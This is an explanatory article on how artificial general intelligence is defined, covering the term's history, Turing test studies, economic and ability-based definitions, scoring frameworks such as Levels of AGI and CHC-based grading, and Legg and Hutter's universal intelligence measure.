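# Artificial general intelligence: how it is defined, and whether machines can solve new problems without being adapted to them

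## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean, and where did the term come from?

Researchers and technology companies use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a machine that can handle many kinds of problems, not only the kind its makers had in mind. The term dates from the 1990s, but the ambition to build such a machine is about as old as the computer. AGI has no agreed definition. According to Musser's September 2026 Scientific American article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, machines reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions, but by others they still lack essential faculties.

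### Models, training and context

A modern AI system is built around a model, a very large mathematical formula that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output. The formula contains adjustable numbers called weights, many billions of them in the larger systems. A computer sets the weights through a process called training. It runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of these steps, the weights capture patterns in the examples. They normally stay fixed after training, so a user's conversations with the model don't change them.

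Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are first trained to predict the next word in a stretch of text. The model assigns a probability to every candidate word, and the error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. The error is near zero when the model gave that word a probability close to 1, and large when it gave it a very low probability. Further training makes replies more likely if people or automatic checks score them highly. To write an answer, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts again.

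When it answers, a model can use only information from its weights or its context window, the maximum length of text that it can process at once. The window holds the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents that the user has supplied. A remark from an earlier chat doesn't affect the answer unless software copies it into the window.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred exam questions with an answer key. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, note an ongoing worry that because benchmarks are narrow and unchanging, a high score may reflect memorised answers or shortcuts instead of reasoning.

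A chess engine and a chatbot illustrate the difference between a narrow system and a general one. The engine takes a chess position and returns a move, which it finds by searching possible continuations and scoring the resulting positions. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, remark that it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program much stronger than Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human player ever. But the engine cannot process a sentence of French, and if the rule for the knight changed, its programmers would have to modify it. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, treats this as typical of narrow AI, which a person has to reprogram or reconfigure after even a small change in the context or task. A chatbot accepts any text, so a user can ask it for a chess move, a translation and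 a job application within minutes without an engineer adapting it, though it may not do them all well.

The chatbot, too, started from one narrow-sounding task, predicting the next word. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that this task is a special case because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and that mastering it lets a system handle an unlimited range of requests. Goertzel, writing about the models of mid-2023, disagreed. He called them "closed-scope" systems because their range, though wider than any one person's, extends only to the kinds of task that people had already put on the internet. The two men could therefore disagree about whether a chatbot is general even if they agreed on everything it does.

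### The imitation game and the early programs

The best-known test of machine intelligence is older than the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague to discuss, with a game. A man and a woman, both out of sight, answer typed questions from an interrogator who has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that the 70 per cent figure many people quote as the standard comes from a separate prediction. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

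Turing meant the game to cover a wide range of abilities. The sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem, and typed conversation could bring in almost any field of human activity. But the game also rewards seeming human, which is different from having a wide range of abilities. In Turing's sample dialogue, the answer to the sum comes after a pause of about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred. Turing granted that a man pretending to be a machine would do badly, since slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away, and that a machine might likewise think quite differently from a person. He thought this objection would not matter if someone built a machine that played well anyway.

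Jones and Bergen ran a Turing test of 1,023 games, in which an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of its games when it was told to play an introverted young person who used slang, and in 36 per cent when it had only minimal instructions. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included as a check, in 23 per cent, so they were not simply guessing. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a similar result in Finnish, although the experimenters had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the final verdict was right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got the opposite result with the older GPT-4 and no time limit, as only one participant mistook the model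 for a person. Temtsin blames short time limits for the earlier passes. That may be right, but GPT-4 was also weaker than the model that later passed, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

Pennachin and Goertzel argued in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of a 2007 book, that passing the Turing test was sufficient for general intelligence but not necessary, since a machine without a body could hardly be expected to chat convincingly about having the flu. The five-minute version of the test seems insufficient, however. In Jones and Bergen's games, 61 per cent of interrogators' conversations involved small talk and only 12 per cent probed knowledge or reasoning. One of the better clues that a participant was human was that they didn't know something any AI would know.

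The first AI researchers had ambitions as broad as Turing's. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* quotes the young field's conjecture that people could describe intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. One early attempt, the General Problem Solver, split a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could handle each one. It solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and arithmetic puzzles with letters in place of digits. Pennachin and Goertzel did not count these as general problems, because the program learned nothing. Cyc, a project from the mid-1980s, tried to write down all of common sense in formal logic, but this work distracted the project from its original aim. Meanwhile, programs for single jobs, such as chess and medical diagnosis, worked well, and most of the field turned to those.

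### Where the phrase came from

The earliest known use of the phrase is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), where Gubrud warned that molecular manufacturing and "advanced artificial general intelligence" could set off an unstable arms race. Gubrud meant machines at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation, such as running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. His argument did not depend on whether these machines resembled a brain.

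The phrase did not catch on until other people arrived at it independently. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of papers on ambitious AI research, provisionally titled "Real AI", which Goertzel thought would cause controversy. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the other suggestions less, and he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The name had the advantage of echoing the "general intelligence" of psychology, the common factor that IQ tests are supposed to measure. The existing term "strong AI" implied that other AI research was weak, and philosophers already used it for a claim about machines having minds.

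In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) admitted that the term was not fully defined and then offered a loose meaning. By their definition, AGI systems have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, can deal with a variety of complex problems in many settings, and can learn to master "new problems that they didn't know about at the time of their creation". The last clause is the most demanding because a system must cope with problems that arise after it is built. Skills that its builders deliberately gave it do not satisfy the clause, however many there are. The clause also leaves room for dispute because it does not specify how much help the system may have while it learns.

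### Human-level AI, superintelligence and consciousness

Three other ideas often travel with AGI, and writers do not always keep them apart.

The first is "human-level AI." Goertzel and Pennachin rejected the label for their book because people are very good at some tasks and poor at others, which makes "human level" hard to apply to a machine designed differently from a person. In a later paper, Goertzel added that computers already multiply large numbers far better than anyone, so by the time a machine matched people in every respect, it would be vastly superhuman in several. He proposed the term "human-capable" AGI for a system at least as good as people in each major aspect of human intelligence and possibly much better in some.

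Superintelligence means ability far beyond people's at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers treat it as the same thing as AGI, as in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on future war published by Marine Corps University. Musser separates the two by treating generality and level of ability as independent. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, and the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. On this view, a machine could be an AGI and still do most things worse than a competent adult, although most modern definitions also set a minimum level. Researchers in Goertzel's circle expected AGI to lead to superintelligence because they saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level.

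Most definitions now in use leave out consciousness, or subjective experience, and describe only what a system does or learns, which an outsider can observe. Gubrud wrote that his systems need not be conscious, but Pennachin and Goertzel's opening chapter describes software with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings". Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge the view that a machine without experience would only simulate intelligence, and they consider adding consciousness as a further dimension of definitions. They leave it out because nobody has a test that could show the view to be false.

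### Two questions that divide the definitions

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, sort the rival definitions by two questions. The first is whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or must be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks people can do, or all important tasks people can do. Together, the answers give eight combinations.

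| Which tasks? | Must do them | Must be able to learn them |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Legg and Marcus Hutter: achieving goals across all computable environments | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind: learning anything computable, given enough time, memory and data |
| Anything important | Illustration: a system that arrives able to do every useful task, including those beyond people | Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence" |
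| Anything people can do | Dan Hendrycks and co-authors: the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | François Chollet: efficiency in acquiring new skills, with people as the reference point |
| Anything important that people can do | OpenAI's charter: outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Illustration: a system that an employer could train for any paid job, like a new recruit |

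The two entries marked as illustrations are hypothetical because none of the definitions that Goldfeder and colleagues discuss clearly fits those combinations. Some of the other placements take judgement. Chollet mentions only "a scope of tasks", but his definition belongs in the third row because he wants to measure progress against human intelligence. Hassabis has also described AGI as a system able to do pretty much any cognitive task that people can do, which would put him in the third row of the other column. Goertzel and Pennachin's definition falls on the learning side, but the "variety" of problems they ask for matches none of the four ranges.

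The scheme also leaves out how well a system must perform. OpenAI's charter requires a system to outperform people, while Hendrycks and his co-authors would accept one that matches a well-educated adult, but the table shows only that they differ over which tasks count.

The first question has the larger effect on how anyone would test for AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a definition based on learning can be tested by measuring how fast a system picks up a new task, whereas a definition based on doing requires a list of tasks that never stops growing. The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same machine. Suppose that an office system did every existing desk job better than the staff on the day of its release, but could not learn a job invented a year later. It would come close to meeting OpenAI's definition but would score badly on Chollet's.

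## How is AGI defined by what a system can do?

A definition of AGI based on what a system can do needs a list of tasks and a standard for each one. Writers have taken the list from paid work, from the full range of mental tasks people do, or from the separate abilities that psychologists test.

### Paid work

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed in 2005 to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", in a passage that Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces. AI programs pass if they can perform the jobs that people ordinarily do. Progress towards human-level AI is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably, though not necessarily better than people. If machines could do 300 jobs on a list of 1,000, the score would be 30 per cent.

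Nilsson's test covers both office and physical jobs. A sample list in his lecture slides includes receptionists, financial examiners, computer programmers, housekeeping cleaners and roofers' helpers. A chatbot without a robot body would fail at many of these. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes the test as even more demanding than asking a robot to enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree. A thousand separate programs, one for each job, could pass the test as literally stated, though none of them would be general. Nilsson argued instead for general-purpose systems that could learn any of the jobs.

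The best-known economic definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test because the machine must outperform people, but looser because it can fall short at some of the work.

The charter does not specify whether "most" is measured by jobs, wages, tasks or hours. Imagine an economy with six clerks, each earning £20,000, and four surgeons, each earning £100,000. A system that outperforms only the clerks covers 60 per cent of the jobs but 23 per cent of the wages, so whether it covers most of the work depends on the measure. The charter also leaves unclear whether the system has to outperform the average worker or the best one.

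"Valuable" is no easier to define. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, note that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence have no well-defined price, though some of their value shows up indirectly in book sales or a successful chief executive's career. Measuring value by wages also excludes unpaid work, so childcare counts when a nursery worker does it but not when a parent does. OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, and Morris and colleagues take this as a sign that the company did not mean to include physical tasks. Excluding them greatly reduces the range of work a system must be able to do to count as AGI.

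The economy also changes in response to machines. When a machine takes over a job, the price of the product tends to fall, and workers move to jobs that machines do badly. If the list of valuable work changes too, it keeps losing the tasks that machines have mastered, so a system could improve every year without getting closer to outperforming people at most of the list. If the list stays fixed, it goes out of date. Two centuries ago, most people in most countries worked on the land, and modern farm machinery outperforms them at nearly all of that work. A self-driving combine harvester would therefore do well against a list from 1800, even though it isn't generally intelligent.

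Another problem, according to Morris and colleagues, is that a machine produces economic value only when somebody uses it. A law or public objection could keep a capable system out of work without changing its abilities. MIRI records that Nilsson later softened the employment test to require only the potential to automate jobs. Definitions based on profit cannot make the same allowance. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues object that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being intelligent.

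OpenAI has not kept to one wording. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", a definition that does not mention work. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) keeps AGI in the company's mission but does not define it. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told reporters in September that the term no longer had any bearing on the agreement with Microsoft and was closer to a mission or a spirit. The charter's definition therefore has less practical effect than it had when a contract depended on the term.

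### Breadth and depth

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind thought AGI should be defined by levels rather than a single threshold. They based this on the numbered levels of driving automation, which let engineers and regulators discuss partly self-driving cars without arguing over whether a car "really" drives itself. Their grid has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

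| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General example (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early program built on simple rules | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and Alexa | None |
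| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None; this would be superintelligence |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For medical diagnosis, the 50th percentile means doing better than half of all doctors, which is far harder than doing better than half of the public. A general system reaches a level when it meets that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. Hardly any individual could reach Level 2 by this rule, since few people have more than a handful of professional skills. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of 2023 competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other things,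 and so placed them at Level 1. Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso", and some writers still use that name.

The grid leaves out consciousness, physical skill and deployment, which people often associate with AGI. Morris and colleagues, like most people who define AGI, exclude consciousness because it concerns the process inside a system and not what the system can do. They think physical skill makes a system more general but isn't required, though they admit this might need revising if machines can learn some facts about the world only by moving around in it. They exclude deployment because whether anyone has put a system to work depends partly on law, ethics and public opinion, which is also their objection to economic definitions.

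"Levels of AGI" requires a general system to perform metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or recognising when to ask for help. Its reasoning is that nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use, so a general system has to be able to learn. This adds an element of the learning-based definitions to a scheme that otherwise grades performance.

The grid helps explain some old disagreements about AGI, in which people used the term for systems as many as three levels apart. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's charter to Level 4 and several academic definitions to Level 2. The claim by Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig that chatbots were already AGIs in 2023 corresponds to Level 1.

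The table is much less useful for placing a particular system, because two people could put the same system on different rows without either making a mistake. Morris and colleagues did not choose the tasks or set the share of them that a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but probably below 100 per cent, because people don't perform consistently across all tasks either. They wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks, and they called their own examples approximate.

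The two columns are also crude. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replace them with graded levels of generality. According to the summary in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the grid treats generality as binary, although the range of tasks a system can master varies by degree. A program that handled all legal work, for instance, would be too broad for the first column and too limited for the second.

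### Mental abilities

Psychologists have spent more than a century working out which mental abilities people have and how to test them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers debated general intelligence largely without reference to this work. Hendrycks and 32 colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, set out to use it. They define AGI as AI that at least matches a "well-educated adult" in both the range and the quality of its thinking, and they fill in the details from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory.

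CHC, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, is based on correlations between test scores. When psychologists give a large group of people many short tests, those who do well on one tend to do well on the others, and some tests correlate especially strongly. Factor analysis is the statistical method that explains these patterns by assuming a small number of hidden abilities. In the simplest case there is one hidden ability, and each test has a "loading", a number for how strongly its scores depend on that ability. The expected correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. If a vocabulary test had a loading of 0.8 and a pattern puzzle 0.7, their scores should correlate at 0.56. If two memory tests correlate more strongly than their loadings predict, the analyst adds a further ability that only the memory tests share.

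The result is a hierarchy whose bottom level has more than 80 narrow abilities, such as spotting a rule from examples. The middle level has broad abilities, such as processing speed and fluid reasoning, which means solving unfamiliar problems. The top level is a single general factor, g. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from McGrew's work, including smell, touch and movement. Most major IQ tests now follow the CHC scheme.

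Hendrycks and colleagues dropped the bodily abilities because they wanted to measure a mind and not its sensors or limbs. They also split long-term memory into storing new information and retrieving old information. This left ten domains, each of which counts for 10 per cent of the total. A system that scores 100 per cent is an AGI.

| Domain | How its ten points divide | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
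|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, understanding other minds 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
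| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, vision 4, combinations of these 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, meaning 3, exact wording or design 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding made-up facts 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Perception 4, generating images 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, music 1 | 0 | 6 |
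| Speed | Ten simple timed tasks, 1 each | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

To build a score, a grader awards points for each narrow ability. GPT-5's 7 for on-the-spot reasoning consists of full marks for deduction, understanding other minds and planning, half marks for induction and nothing for adaptation. One test of adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the person taking it has to work out an unstated sorting rule after being told only whether each attempt was right. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but supply no fixed set of questions, so a grader can use the best tests available at the time and companies can't train a model on a set answer key. Two graders may give different scores, a drawback that Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

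The first version of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, from October 2025, gave GPT-5 a total of 58 per cent, and many later writers repeat that figure. The December version gives 57 per cent, and GPT-4 has 27 per cent in both. The age of the scores matters more than the one-point change, because in August 2026 the project page still listed only these two models. Newer models may well score higher, but the published figures don't show by how much.

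Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. A typical test is to ask a model about something from an earlier session, such as a person's name or the ending of a draft novel. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to amnesia. Developers work around it by putting a lot of text into the context window, which uses working memory in place of long-term memory. Similarly, they can give a search tool to a model that makes up facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they give a false impression of generality. They argue that a long context takes a lot of computation to process and doesn't scale to jobs that require weeks of accumulated experience.

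One objection is that a test designed for people may measure something else in a machine. Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, points out that human tests are meant to distinguish between people, on the assumption that everyone taking them shares the basic features of human intelligence. Repeating a long string of digits is a sign of good working memory in a person, and people with good working memory tend to reason well, but a pocket calculator stores digits perfectly and cannot reason. The correlations behind CHC were found in people and may not hold in machines.

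Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. They test the narrow abilities one at a time, so they do not have to infer reasoning from memory. They also advise graders to rephrase questions and treat success on any one dataset as necessary but not sufficient. These measures support using the list of abilities as a checklist. They do less to justify inferring from a passed test the wider competence that the same result would indicate in a person, and that inference is the main reason for using human tests.

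Another objection concerns the total, because adding up points lets a strength make up for a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this themselves. A system with 90 per cent overall and nothing for memory storage would be seriously impaired, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different average instead. For n domain scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

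M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

At p = 1, the formula is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores, and at p = −1 it becomes the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58 per cent to 24, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7.

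The principle is sound, but the result depends on how zeros are handled. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, whose size affects the result. Fourati also notes that 24 per cent is close to GPT-5's scores of 10 to 18 per cent on a hard set of reasoning puzzles. This is weak support, because two percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance.

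*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts the phrase "well-educated adult" as a strength because psychologists have population norms for their tests, though it treats how the tests were adapted and weighted as discretionary. But Hendrycks and colleagues explain that full marks represent someone "highly proficient" who has mastered every tested area, not just a person with a degree. Many graduates have forgotten their calculus and would lose points. Since a machine needs 100 per cent, the standard is closer to an ideal student than to a typical educated person.

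### Google DeepMind's ten abilities

In March 2026, a Google DeepMind group published a framework that avoids several of these problems. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into eight basic abilities and two that combine them. The basic ones are:

- perception
- generation, which covers producing speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
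- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting distraction

The combined abilities are problem solving and social cognition. Speed is one of Hendrycks's ten domains but is not on this list. Burnell and colleagues think it should be measured separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

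Their procedure starts with a broad set of private tasks that the system cannot have seen in training. A large sample of people then does the same tasks under the same conditions, including instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma, which is a more definite group than "well-educated adults". For each ability, the researchers work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms. They do not add the ten results together, so a system below the human median on even one ability has a significant weakness, however well it does on the others.

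So far this is a plan for measurement. Burnell and colleagues published three profiles, all of hypothetical systems, and say that good tests are lacking for much of their list of abilities. The announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five abilities with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

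### Scoring an invented system

Suppose a company releases a system with a specialist's knowledge of every field. It writes and reasons well and works quickly, but it retains nothing from a session after it ends. If it learns a firm's filing rules on Monday, it can follow them all day but has to learn them again on Tuesday.

Under the economic definitions, the result depends on whether we count tasks or whole jobs. Suppose every office job consists of ten tasks, seven that fit into one session and three that depend on earlier weeks, such as keeping a promise to a client. A system that outperforms people at only the seven short tasks does better at 70 per cent of all tasks, which is "most" of the work. But it cannot do a single complete job, so it scores zero on Nilsson's test. Employers might then reorganise the work so that one person keeps track of earlier weeks for several copies of the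 system. As Davis observes, a new technology often changes the whole process instead of taking over a person's part in it, and then we learn little about how useful the machine is by comparing it with existing jobs.

Suppose a system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks but forgets every new skill overnight. It looks like Expert AGI on the grid, though the general column includes learning new skills. Morris and colleagues write that finding tasks people can typically do and the system can't is enough to rule out a level, and recalling yesterday's meeting is such a task. But they expect the pass mark to be below 100 per cent, which would allow some failures. They leave open whether any tasks are compulsory, so the system's level is undecided.

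If the system scores 10 points each for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, 8 each for reasoning, working memory and hearing, 7 each for retrieval, vision and speed, and 0 for memory storage, Hendrycks's method gives it 75 per cent, well above GPT-5 but short of AGI. Fourati's measure gives it roughly 30 per cent. If the company improved memory storage from 0 to 3 points, Hendrycks's total would rise only to 78 per cent, while Fourati's would rise to about 74. The ordinary average barely changes even though the improvement would transform the product, while Fourati's measure is so sensitive near zero that a modest memory removes most of the penalty for having none.

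Burnell and colleagues would report a profile that is high except in memory, where it is far lower. They would not necessarily lower the system's score for learning, because they class forgetting something already learned as a failure of memory. Suppose the company then adds a notebook, and the system writes down what it has learned and reads its notes every morning. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a system together with its built-in tools, so the notebook could close much of the gap if the people in the comparison had notebooks too. Hendrycks and colleagues would be more likely to call the notebook a contortion, since they do not accept looking up stored facts as a substitute for memory that changes with experience.

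## How is AGI defined by how well a system learns?

A list of jobs or mental abilities can include only what people have already thought of. Some researchers therefore define intelligence by how well a system handles situations that no one anticipated. They disagree about whether the definition should take into account how much computing power, built-in knowledge or practice the system uses.

### Reward across all environments

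Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, developed the most general of these definitions with the theorist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared psychologists' definitions and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula.

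An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. The agent isn't told the rules, so it has to learn from the rewards which actions work.

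The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, treated as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1.
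- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the data is preferable. IQ tests rely on the same principle. After 2, 4, 6, 8 the expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next.

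Goldfeder and colleagues class this measure with the definitions based on doing, because it adds up an agent's results. But the agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in, so it can seldom get good results without learning. How fast it learns also affects its score. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent gets a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last, and the reward halves every turn. An agent that needs two extra turns to spot the pattern loses three quarters of the total. The chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in any other environment. A crude program that records which action has led to the best rewards after each observation would score higher.

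Suppose only two environments exist: X, with a complexity of 3, and Y, with a complexity of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in X and 0.1 in Y, so its score is 0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.03125, or 0.116. Agent B earns 0.5 in X and 1.0 in Y, so its score is 0.094. B collects more reward overall, but A scores higher because it does better in the simpler environment.

Nobody can calculate the real sum, because it has infinitely many terms and no program can work out K for every environment. To prove that a program is the shortest, a researcher would have to rule out every shorter one, and some of those keep running with no sign of whether they will ever stop. Finding a short program proves that K is at most that program's length in bits, but a shorter program may still exist.

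Legg and Hutter offered a definition and left the test for later. They suggested trying an agent on a large random sample of environments and replacing K with Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Doubling the running time adds one bit to Kt, so a search can discard slow programs, which makes Kt computable. The C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado published in 1998, already used Kt to grade puzzles like those in IQ tests. The series a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9, and the series a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which continues with g, has a complexity of 12. Legg and Hutter's main criticism of the C-test was that the person or machine taking it only predicts and never acts. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) developed a practical version of their interactive measure, though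 it can only approximate the formula.

### The choice of reference machine

Complexity also depends on the computer that runs the programs. Theorists use a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, but there are infinitely many of these, and they differ much as programming languages do. A language with a built-in command for chess can describe the game in a few characters, while a language without one needs pages of rules. Legg and Hutter call the machine used to measure complexity the reference machine.

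Another reference machine could give X a complexity of 5 and Y a complexity of 3. Agent A's score would then fall to 0.041 and B's would rise to 0.141, even though the agents are the same and each environment's complexity has changed by only two bits.

Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translator program, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of the translator. That limit is enough for some purposes, such as predicting a sequence, where starting with the wrong machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes before the data correct the bad start. But a difference of ten bits in K changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter admitted that a change of machine could reorder agents, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machines were simple.

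Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the problem was worse than that. They studied AIXI, the theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible Υ. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives the simpler ones more weight and plans with unlimited computing power. Leike and Hutter took an arbitrary policy, which could be as foolish as always doing nothing, and imagined an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives any reward again if the agent departs from it. With a suitable reference machine, this environment is so simple that it gets about half of the total weight. AIXI therefore sticks to the policy to avoid losing all future reward, and so never discovers that departing from it would not have that effect.

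The reassurance about prediction doesn't extend to an agent that acts, because an agent sees only the consequences of what it does, whereas a predictor sees the same data whatever it believes. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI can score close to the minimum if the scorer uses a different machine from the one AIXI plans with, and that any computable policy can score close to the maximum on a machine chosen to suit it. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

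Such machines are contrived, so an obvious answer is to allow only natural ones, but "natural" is hard to define. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that accepting only machines with a short translator to and from some standard machine just moves the choice to the standard machine. Averaging over machines doesn't help either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a weighted average over all universal machines amounts to using some single machine, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine.

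Another response is to accept that the choice of machine is a convention. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one simple machine, just as people can agree on a meeting point without a reason to prefer that place. This would make scores comparable between laboratories, but it wouldn't show that the chosen machine gives a better measure of intelligence than another.

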